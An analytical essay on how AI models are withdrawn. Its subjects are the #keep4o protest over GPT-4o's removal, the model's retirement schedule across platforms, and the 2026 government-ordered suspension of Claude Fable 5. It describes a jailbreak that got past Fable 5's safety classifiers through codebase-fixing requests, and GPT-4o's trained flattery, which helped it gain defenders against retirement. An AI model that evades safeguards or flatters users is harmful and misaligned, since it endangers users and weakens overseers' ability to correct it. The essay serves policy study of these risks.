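The protest on X used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts that used it between August 6 and 14, 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers marked every post for ten features, such as companionship or use of GPT-4o at work, and their markings agreed closely.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it. About 6% did both. One person whose Team account did not yet have GPT-4o back wrote "I lost Solace today", apparently using a name they had given the model. Another, who ran a creative business, called the loss without notice a "huge blow". Most posts (59%) showed none of the ten features, and many of those were probably short demands for the model's return.

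These are shares of posts, not of people. The average account in Lai's sample posted about four times in nine days, so a small number of very active users could have written a large share of the posts. Lai also notes that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

Users of companion apps had mourned chatbots before. Lai cites research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate and on Replika, whose users described its removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as the death of their companion. The grief in August 2025 was new because it was for one model inside a general-purpose service that otherwise carried on as usual.

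Lai argues that people's loss of choice turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Lai used word lists to score how strongly each post complained of losing a choice, and found that posts with higher scores tended to use the language of rights and consent more often. Lai is right to treat this as an association and not as proof of cause, because someone who complains that OpenAI took away a choice is already close to saying that users should have one. Individual posts support the argument more persuasively. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right.

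Attachment to GPT-4o seems to have been more common in Japanese posts. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from August 8 and 9, more than 90% of them from X. Naito and a version of GPT-5 separately sorted each post into one of six categories, and Naito decided the 27 on which they disagreed. Attachment was the main theme of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI.

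Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that people in Japan define themselves more through relationships, but did not test that explanation. The study compared posts by language, not nationality, and found them by keyword, so the two samples may have come from different kinds of user. Naito also put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category. These posts were more often in Japanese, which would have widened the gap, though probably not by enough to account for it.

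Wu's study is much larger and covers both removals. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies and reposts, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, by the reasons people gave and by what they asked for. People wanted access to the model, but they also complained about changes to GPT-4o while it was still available, doubted that its successors were adequate replacements and questioned how OpenAI had made its decisions. Wu concludes that, for users, a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one.

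Wu's search found only people who used the campaign's hashtag, and it missed posts deleted before it was run. The sorting will also be harder to repeat once GPT-4o mini shuts down.

The three studies cannot show how many ChatGPT users minded losing GPT-4o, because they sampled people who had chosen to post about it. Only OpenAI knew how many people still used the model, and it did not publish a figure until it removed GPT-4o again.

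### Restrictions after the model's return

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users in August 2025, it already knew about problems with the model. In April it had rolled back an update because the new version flattered users too much. About a week before the GPT-5 launch, in a post that Willison quotes, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

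OpenAI then restricted GPT-4o without removing it. On September 2, 2025, it announced that ChatGPT could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat on "sensitive and emotional topics". A subscriber who had picked GPT-4o to talk about their feelings might therefore get an answer from GPT-5.

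This was a partial withdrawal, aimed at the conversations in which OpenAI thought GPT-4o did worst. It was quicker to introduce than a full removal would have been, because users kept access to the model. But if users' accounts are accurate, it also affected other conversations. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) quotes a subscriber of three years who complained of being flagged for discussing Airbnb. The subscriber said this happened with GPT-4o but never with o3 or GPT-4.1, and concluded that OpenAI had heavily restricted GPT-4o.

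Restrictions of this kind also made GPT-4o less attractive to the people who had fought to keep it, which would have reduced its use. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

### The removal in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed "more time to transition" and preferred its warmth. Since then, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

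If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users it had in August would be about 700,000 people, or somewhat fewer if it counted only those active on a given day. OpenAI's rules kept the share low, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o and they had to select it in place of the default. Among people who could choose it, the share must have been higher than 0.1%, perhaps much higher.

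Fifteen days was hardly the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised, and is about what OpenAI gives API customers for preview models. But 190 days passed between the two removals, close to the six months' notice that API customers get for a fully released model. If OpenAI had announced on August 7 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in six months, subscribers would have lost it at almost the same time, but they would have known the date and avoided the sudden removal in August.

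Users protested again. Nairametrics reported complaints from subscribers straight after the announcement, and the campaign was still going eight months later. In October the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) described supporters crowding into a Reddit question-and-answer session with Altman to say that the new models had got worse and to ask for GPT-4o back. Its article, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), also quotes a supporter who had campaigned every day and insisted that this was neither stubbornness nor illness.

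This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had told users in August that usage would determine how long it kept the model, and by January usage was low. The replacements had also had months to improve, whereas in August users judged GPT-5 on a day when part of it was broken. Cost may have mattered too. VentureBeat noted in November 2025 that OpenAI charged API customers twice as much for text sent to GPT-4o as for text sent to GPT-5.1, though prices are only a rough guide to what a model costs to run.

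Some campaigners have changed their demands. On October 7, 2026, a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. OpenAI could keep its training data and methods secret and would no longer have to run the model. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered the model too old to offer but too valuable to release. Someone on OpenAI's developer forum made the same request for Sora 2, the company's video model, shortly before its shutdown.

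Publishing GPT-4o's weights would satisfy people who want the model, at little running cost to OpenAI. But OpenAI could not take the weights back, even if somebody later found a serious danger in the model.

### GPT-4o outside ChatGPT

Neither removal from ChatGPT affected the other places where GPT-4o ran. The table gives the end date for each and how many days it falls after August 7, 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT. Some of the dates are planned, and the companies may still change them.

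| Where GPT-4o ran | End date | Days after August 7, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free users | From Aug 7, 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, paying users | Feb 13, 2026 | 190 |
| OpenAI API, chatgpt-4o-latest | Feb 17, 2026 | 194 |
| Azure, Standard deployments of the two older versions | Mar 31, 2026 | 236 |
| ChatGPT, custom GPTs of business and education customers | Apr 3, 2026 | 239 |
| Azure, Standard deployments in Australia East | Jun 3, 2026 | 300 |
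| Azure Government, November 2024 version | Oct 1, 2026 | 420 |
| OpenAI API, May 2024 snapshot | Oct 23, 2026 | 442 |
| OpenAI API, August and November 2024 snapshots | Jan 14, 2027 | 525 |
| Azure, May 2024 version, remaining deployments | Jan 14, 2027 | 525 |
| Core42, November 2024 version | Apr 14, 2027 | 615 |
| Azure, customers' fine-tuned versions | Oct 1, 2027 | 785 |

OpenAI will stop serving GPT-4o through its standard API 525 days after it first removed the model from ChatGPT. Microsoft plans to run customised copies for more than eight months after that.

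Customers attached to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o lost it much earlier than the table suggests. The API name chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the version that ChatGPT used. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, which customers could have kept using, but Wu found in August 2026 that it had never done so. When OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, developers lost the closest thing to the model that the campaigners had been talking to. The GPT-4o that remained in the API was an older version, whose newest dated snapshot is from November 2024.

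Microsoft has changed GPT-4o's retirement dates on Azure several times. Standard deployments in Australia East got about two months beyond the March 31 date that applied elsewhere. Fernando (2026), in *Azure OpenAI Australia East Standard*, asked what would replace GPT-4o there. A volunteer moderator replied that the Azure portal listed June 3 as the retirement date, but that Microsoft had not yet confirmed a successor. In June, Microsoft listed October 1 for all three versions of GPT-4o.

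By December the retirement date for the oldest version had moved again. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, a count taken from Microsoft's live schedule on December 6, lists January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for the May 2024 version. Azure will have run that version for 83 days longer than OpenAI did. Microsoft's policy is that retirement dates "aren't extendable". In practice this seems to mean that a single customer cannot get more time, but Microsoft can change the date for everyone.

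KBY's count covers every retirement up to the end of January and includes no other text version of GPT-4o, so Microsoft must either have shut the other two down already or given them later dates. According to *Model Deprecations and Retirements*, Core42, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, plans to offer the November 2024 version until April 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI drops it from its own API. If Core42 gets the model through Azure, Microsoft has probably postponed that version's retirement.

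Press reports often confused the many dates. On November 18, 2025, OpenAI told API customers that chatgpt-4o-latest, a text-only model, would shut down in three months. The notice covered no other model, and OpenAI kept every dated snapshot in the API for at least eight more months. KMJournal reported the notice as the end of GPT-4o in the API. VentureBeat at first reported that it would affect applications that used GPT-4o for images and sound, then corrected the article. The corrected article still gives the shutdown date as February 16, while OpenAI's list gives February 17.

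OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether when it launched GPT-5, and added a "legacy" setting for the model after people protested. VentureBeat's article also wrongly says that OpenAI moved GPT-4o behind that setting at launch. Moving a model within a menu is not a withdrawal, so the error matters to anyone who cites the case as evidence about withdrawals.

Developers were also confused. Patel saw the news that GPT-4o was leaving ChatGPT, received a separate notice about Azure, and asked on Microsoft's forum which one applied, to be able to switch models before a live product failed.

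The API shutdown has caused far less protest than the removals from ChatGPT. The thread on OpenAI's developer forum complaining about the short notice had about 200 views and no replies by mid-November, while the campaign to save GPT-4o trended on X in October. API customers may have been less attached to the model's personality, or they may have complained privately to OpenAI. Kim's study suggests another explanation, that many of them will not notice the shutdown until January.

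### Whether the attachment was itself a danger

Some people at OpenAI saw the protest as a reason to remove GPT-4o. On November 6, 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned", meaning its behaviour fell short of what its makers should want, and hoped it would die soon. Roon later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The argument is that people tend to like warm answers that agree with them, so the model learned to flatter its users, mirror their emotions and sometimes go along with their delusions. Users who felt understood used it more, and some campaigned to keep it. On this view, the campaign was a symptom of the problem, and GPT-4o gained defenders through its training, without planning to avoid retirement.

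If that is right, the models that most need withdrawing could be among the hardest to withdraw. Naito reaches a similar conclusion from the August 2025 posts, arguing that once many people are attached to a model, they experience a safety change as the loss of a companion, and companies and regulators have less time to act without a backlash. Naito wants developers to measure attachment before and during a model's release, and to phase out such models gradually with a short overlap between old and new.

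A weakness of Roon's argument is that it treats every defence of GPT-4o as evidence against the model. Some users wanted it back for ordinary reasons, such as creative work, and many of the complaints Lai studied were about how OpenAI had removed it. Users could also have become attached to the model because it helped them. To tell if the attachment was a sign of harm, someone would have to find out whether heavy users of GPT-4o came to more harm than heavy users of other models, but the studies of #keep4o looked only at what people posted.

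OpenAI's reversal in August was a commercial decision. Altman offered GPT-4o only to paying users, withheld GPT-4.5 from most of them because of its cost, and based how long GPT-4o would stay on usage. OpenAI never told users that it was removing the model because it was dangerous, so it could appease angry subscribers without accepting a risk it had announced. Bringing back a model a day after calling it unsafe would have been much harder to defend. The case is therefore weak evidence that a company would reverse an emergency halt.

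The GPT-4o case is better evidence about less clear-cut dangers. OpenAI knew that the model had handled some vulnerable users badly, but it did not treat this as an emergency and kept selling the model to subscribers for six more months. Customers' dependence on the model did not delay its removal in August, which came without notice, but it did affect whether the removal lasted. A company that withdraws a model on partial evidence of harm could face the same pressure to bring it back, especially if it has not explained the harm to its users.

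A sudden halt can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the case on TikTok and thought ChatGPT should be much more careful with people who ask it for advice about their lives. But Fiesler also recognized that someone who already relied on GPT-4o for such advice could suffer a sudden loss if OpenAI removed it without warning. The overlap that Naito recommends would make the change easier for them, but would also leave them with the model for longer.

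## Withdrawals carried out within hours

OpenAI seems to have taken more than a day to remove GPT-4o from every ChatGPT account in August 2025, and the model stayed available in the API. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its own and its partners' platforms. Anthropic's API stopped answering requests for Claude Fable 5 less than five hours after the order arrived. Outsiders recorded several of the steps as they happened, so this withdrawal can be timed almost to the minute.

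Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only three days earlier, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, was put behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block help with tasks such as hacking. Anyone who fully bypassed the classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5.

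### A request that failed and an order that worked

The recall began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude on Bedrock. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to do work that its classifiers were supposed to block. Amazon called US officials about it on the night of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

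Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. Both models were still on sale when the deadline passed. The written order, an export-control directive, arrived almost three hours later, at 5:21 p.m.

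David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a different account of the same hours. In a post that Nolan summarises, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly issued the order. The two sides disagree about how much the officials explained. But in both accounts Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order, so it complied because the order had legal force.

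### From the order to the last answer

The table gives times in UTC, four hours ahead of Eastern time in June.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 12, 17:00 | Government phones Anthropic and sets a 90-minute deadline | −4 h 21 min |
| Jun 12, 18:30 | Deadline passes | −2 h 51 min |
| Jun 12, 21:21 | Written order reaches Anthropic | 0 |
| Jun 13, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
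| Jun 13, 01:01 | A user still has Fable 5 in claude.ai and Claude Code | 3 h 40 min |
| Jun 13, 01:26 | Amazon announces that it is revoking access on Bedrock | 4 h 5 min |
| Jun 13, 01:58 | Anthropic's API answers that user's last successful request | 4 h 37 min |
| Jun 13, 01:59 | The same user's next request fails | 4 h 38 min |
| Jun 13, 08:25 | Netlify reports that requests through its gateway are failing | 11 h 4 min |

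Most of these times are when a company publicly announced a suspension, and requests may stop earlier or later. Anthropic's status page carried the headline "We've suspended access" at 00:50, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), but the models were still answering requests then.

After reading Anthropic's announcement, the developer Willison (2026) noted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that Fable 5 still worked at 01:01 UTC. Willison then ran a script that sent "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API about once a minute. Judging by its pace, the script started at about 01:20. It received 36 replies, the last at 01:57:59. The 37th request failed at 01:59:00, 69 minutes after the notice.

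This is one account on one platform, and other customers may have lost the model at different times if Anthropic cut them off in groups. Axios reported that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Eastern time (02:00 UTC), so Willison's account probably lost access at about the same time as most.

The failed request returned a 404, the same code as for a retired model, but with a more helpful message. It included a notice that Fable 5 was not available, an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's explanation, so a programmer who saw the error in a log would not have had to look for a bug. Anthropic must therefore have written the message before it withdrew the model.

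Anthropic has not explained how it spent the four and a half hours. It kept arguing with officials after it learned that export rules were coming. It also had to work out what the order required, write a statement for its customers and ask its partners to act. The statement must have been ready by 00:50, because the status notice linked to it. The shutdown itself probably took only a small part of that time, although 69 minutes passed between the notice and the cut-off on the API.

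If the danger was as serious as officials believed, the delay before the order matters more than the time Anthropic took to comply with it. Amazon reported the danger on Thursday night, and Anthropic's API served its last recorded request for the model on Friday night, so the model stayed on sale for about a day after the report. Anthropic took less than a fifth of that time to comply.

### Partners and gateways

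Amazon's notice is the clearest record of a developer asking a partner to withdraw a model. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the notice, which states that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The request must have reached Amazon within four hours and five minutes of the order. Amazon posted the notice 33 minutes before Anthropic's own API stopped, so it was not waiting for Anthropic to go first. Nobody is known to have tested Bedrock that night as Willison tested Anthropic's API, and Amazon may have finished revoking access before or after its notice.

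Amazon had little to switch off because Fable 5 was available in few Bedrock regions. Channy (2026), announcing the launch on Amazon's blog, listed only Northern Virginia and Stockholm, whereas Sonnet 4 was running in 23 regions when Anthropic retired it.

There is also no sign that Amazon stopped selling Fable 5 on its Bedrock platform before Anthropic asked it to, although Amazon thought its finding serious enough to call the government at night. Amazon could have limited access on Bedrock by itself, but it would have been breaking its own terms on its own judgement.

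Copilot must also have lost Fable 5, because GitHub (2026) announced on X on July 1 that it had re-enabled the model. The post does not give the time of the cut-off.

Google Cloud and Microsoft, the other two large clouds, left almost no record of the suspension. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch on June 9 but mention neither the suspension nor the return, so a customer relying on them would think the model had been available all along. The main evidence that the model was suspended on these two clouds is Anthropic's later promise to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic itself runs the Claude models on Foundry, so it could have blocked this one without Microsoft's help.

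The order named two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Microsoft kept selling them. On June 29, while Fable 5 was still suspended, it declared Claude on Foundry ready for production use, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

Many developers reach Claude through a gateway, a service that offers models from several companies through one connection. If a gateway sends its requests to Anthropic, they fail as soon as Anthropic blocks the model, whatever the gateway does. Netlify, a web-hosting company, seems to have run a gateway of this kind. Its notice, copied in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), came almost six and a half hours after Willison's first failure. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before the model came back, so "resolved" can only have meant that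 Netlify had nothing more to report.

A gateway that uses several hosts has to block every route to a model, because otherwise it could keep sending requests through another host. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* announced that it had closed both its routes to the model, through Anthropic and through Bedrock, and had set its software never to choose Fable 5 as a fallback. It gave a strange reason for the suspension, "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. One of the two replacements it suggested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired four months earlier. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* cited the government's directive and said Vercel did not know if or when the model would return.

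### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not require Anthropic to shut the models down, and Americans could lawfully have gone on using both.

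The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as requests came in. It already prohibited use from within China, but an IP address shows only roughly where a person is, not their nationality. Checking was even harder for API traffic, because the account belongs to a business and the request may come from one of its employees or from a member of the public using its product. To apply the order only to the people it covered, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of these users too.

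US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which is probably why the order was not limited to foreign addresses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised businesses to consider whether they now need to check the nationality of people who use AI through them.

A developer that had already verified its users could have kept serving most Americans. Without verification, a measure aimed at some users was as disruptive as a complete halt. Officials who want to stop only a model's riskiest use would face the same difficulty unless the developer has built a way to separate that use from the rest.

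The clause about employees also caused problems. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad and need its models for their work. Some may have been among the people best placed to study the flaw that prompted the order.

### How serious the bypass was

The government was worried because Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, so its safety depends on its safeguards. Outsiders had found a way around part of them within days of the launch. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, which had treated the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

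A further allegation has much weaker support. Nolan relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the allegation.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow one unlocks a particular behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic had said at launch that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and no tester had found a universal one for Fable 5. In its first statement, Anthropic described Amazon's technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known.

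On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had by then repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It said Amazon's technique bypassed the classifiers only for routine defensive work within that margin.

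If that is right, attackers could still get whatever they lost with Fable 5's withdrawal from a weaker model that remained on sale. But the tests cover only what Amazon's report contained, not how far a determined attacker could have pushed the same technique in the following weeks. Officials had to guess at that on a Friday afternoon. The government has published no evidence that the technique would have reached further.

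Two outside opinions favour Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report. According to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department's own testing body, CAISI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

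Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. The letter did not describe the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set in law and based on technical facts. It also said the standard applied here would stop every new model in the industry. Officials answered that only Mythos-level models are at issue. That limits the last objection for now, but will do so less as other companies catch up.

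Officials may not have time for a full hearing in an emergency, but by their own account they had spent hours on the phone with Anthropic, which was long enough to write down their concerns. The two sides had also been fighting since February over the military's use of Claude, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a continuation of that dispute. Sacks denied any connection between the two. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not decide whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security.

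People outside the United States lost access to the model because of a decision by a government they had no say in. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Other countries may therefore be less willing to support a halt ordered by Washington, even when they share the fear behind it.

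### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government evidently trusted these users more than it trusted the safeguards on the public version.

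The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

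Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that soon after the model's return, users complained about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions. By Anthropic's account of the bypass, the classifier prevents little harm and was mainly useful for getting the model back on sale, while by the government's account it fixed the vulnerability that justified the order.

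Politics may have mattered as much as the filter. Some outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and to concern that foreign rivals would gain while a leading American model was unavailable. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes this as analysis, not an official explanation. Anthropic also had reasons to settle, including its preparations to sell shares to the public.

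Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days. The table shows what is known about the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on each platform.

| Platform | Return |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, selected US organisations | After approval on June 26 |
| Amazon Bedrock, US route | Working by 06:50 UTC on July 1 |
| Anthropic's apps and API | July 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | July 1 |
| Vercel's gateway | July 1 |
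| DigitalOcean | By July 1 |
| Google Cloud | After about June 30, and by August |
| Microsoft Foundry | Soon after July 1 |

Amazon Bedrock is the best-documented platform. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer from Fable 5 there at 06:50 UTC on July 1, when it was still June 30 in California, so Amazon may have been serving the model before Anthropic's own platforms were. But Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that only the route that spreads requests across US regions worked. The worldwide route returned errors, and in all five regions that Classmethod tried, Bedrock's newer endpoint returned an error saying that the model did not exist. A test of whether Amazon had restored the model could therefore succeed or fail depending on the route or endpoint used. Tests of a shutdown have the same weakness, since a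 failed request on one route doesn't show that the model is unavailable on the others.

There is less evidence for the other platforms. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* and DigitalOcean (2026) confirmed that the model was back on their services. Google Cloud promised at the end of June that Fable 5 would return soon, and its *Claude Fable 5* listed the model as generally available by August. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports only that access on the three big clouds "followed soon after" July 1.

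Anthropic used the return to propose a common way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to damage power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal doesn't set a score at which a developer should withdraw the model.

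### OpenAI's rollback in April 2025

A developer has also undone a release within days on its own judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said in a post the following week that it had rolled out the update on April 24 and 25 and then spent two days monitoring how people used it. Its tests before release had looked good, but none measured flattery, and some testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

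By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it took that long to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

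OpenAI took a day and Anthropic only an evening because OpenAI was replacing one version with another while hundreds of millions of people expected ChatGPT to keep working. It presumably had to load the old version onto computers that were busy answering questions. Anthropic refused API requests for Fable 5, which takes almost no computing power, and told customers to use Opus 4.8. A developer can stop a model much faster if it is willing to let its customers' software fail than if it wants to avoid interrupting service.

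The rollback also shows that a fix can come before a withdrawal, since the change to the system prompt reached users at least a day before the old model did. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce a filter that satisfied the government, and until then the order left it no option between full access and none.

### What made the June recall easy

Fable 5 had been available to customers for three days, so few businesses could have tested it, built it into a product and come to depend on it. Some also had reasons not to start. GitHub switched it off by default for companies that use Copilot, and to enable it, administrators had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, which it does not do with other Claude models in Copilot. Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that presumably counts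 everyone who could have opened it. Most of them could return to whatever they had been using the week before.

Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, the model they had been using. It ran on the same platforms and accepted the same kind of request, so many customers only had to change the model name. If the fault had been in something that several Claude models shared, such as their training data, Anthropic might have had no safe model to recommend. The June case was closer to this than it seemed at the time, because Opus 4.8 turned out to be able to find the flaws described in Amazon's report too. A government that applied its reasoning strictly would have had to consider stopping Opus 4.8 as well, and far more customers depended on that model.

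The companies involved also had few reasons to resist. Amazon had raised the alarm itself, the main hosts were American companies, and the directive gave every partner a public justification for breaking its promises to customers. The models had not been on sale long enough for customers to build up years of fine-tuned copies and reserved capacity, and their weights were not public.

This withdrawal was in one respect harder than a company's own safety recall would be, because Anthropic disagreed with the order and had to withdraw the newest and most capable model it sold. It still complied the same evening. That afternoon, when it had received only a request, it had not withdrawn the model despite hours of calls and a 90-minute deadline.

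## What an emergency halt would need beyond a retirement

Anthropic refused the government's request to withdraw Fable 5 but obeyed its later order. The outcome in June 2026 therefore depended on who had the authority to stop the model. Routine retirements rarely raise the question of authority, because each company retires a model on its own platform when it chooses. An emergency halt has to reach every platform at about the same time, and no company or government has authority over all of them.

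### What companies can order

A developer can refuse requests on its own platforms at any time, and a safety exception lets OpenAI do so without breaking its notice policy. On a partner's platform, the developer can only ask the partner to stop serving the model. A cloud company likewise controls only the endpoints it runs. If Amazon had withdrawn Fable 5 from Bedrock when its researchers found the bypass, Anthropic would still have been selling the model through its own API.

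Many developers run their own platforms on computers rented from cloud companies, so a cloud company could also stop a dangerous model there by switching off the machines. O'Brien and colleagues discuss computing power as a second place from which to oversee deployed models. Switching off the machines would also stop every other model running on them and would probably breach the rental contract. A cloud company would be unlikely to do this without a court order, unless the developer had lost control of its own systems and asked for help.

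### US export controls

The June order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig. The government did not publish the order at the time. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China. They are quick to issue because each goes to one company and needs no general rule.

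It is doubtful whether the law covers a hosted model, because foreign customers of Fable 5 receive only the model's answers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to such use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

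The government could argue that some of the answers count as controlled technology, for example if they contain the information needed to build hacking tools. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the letter identified no such answers and required a licence for the two models themselves. The bureau that runs the export rules has also said that information is not released just because someone could access it. The essay adds that the department could, in principle, have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

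Anthropic complied within hours and the department lifted the controls 18 days later, so the argument seems never to have reached a court. A developer that wanted to challenge a future order would have reasonable grounds.

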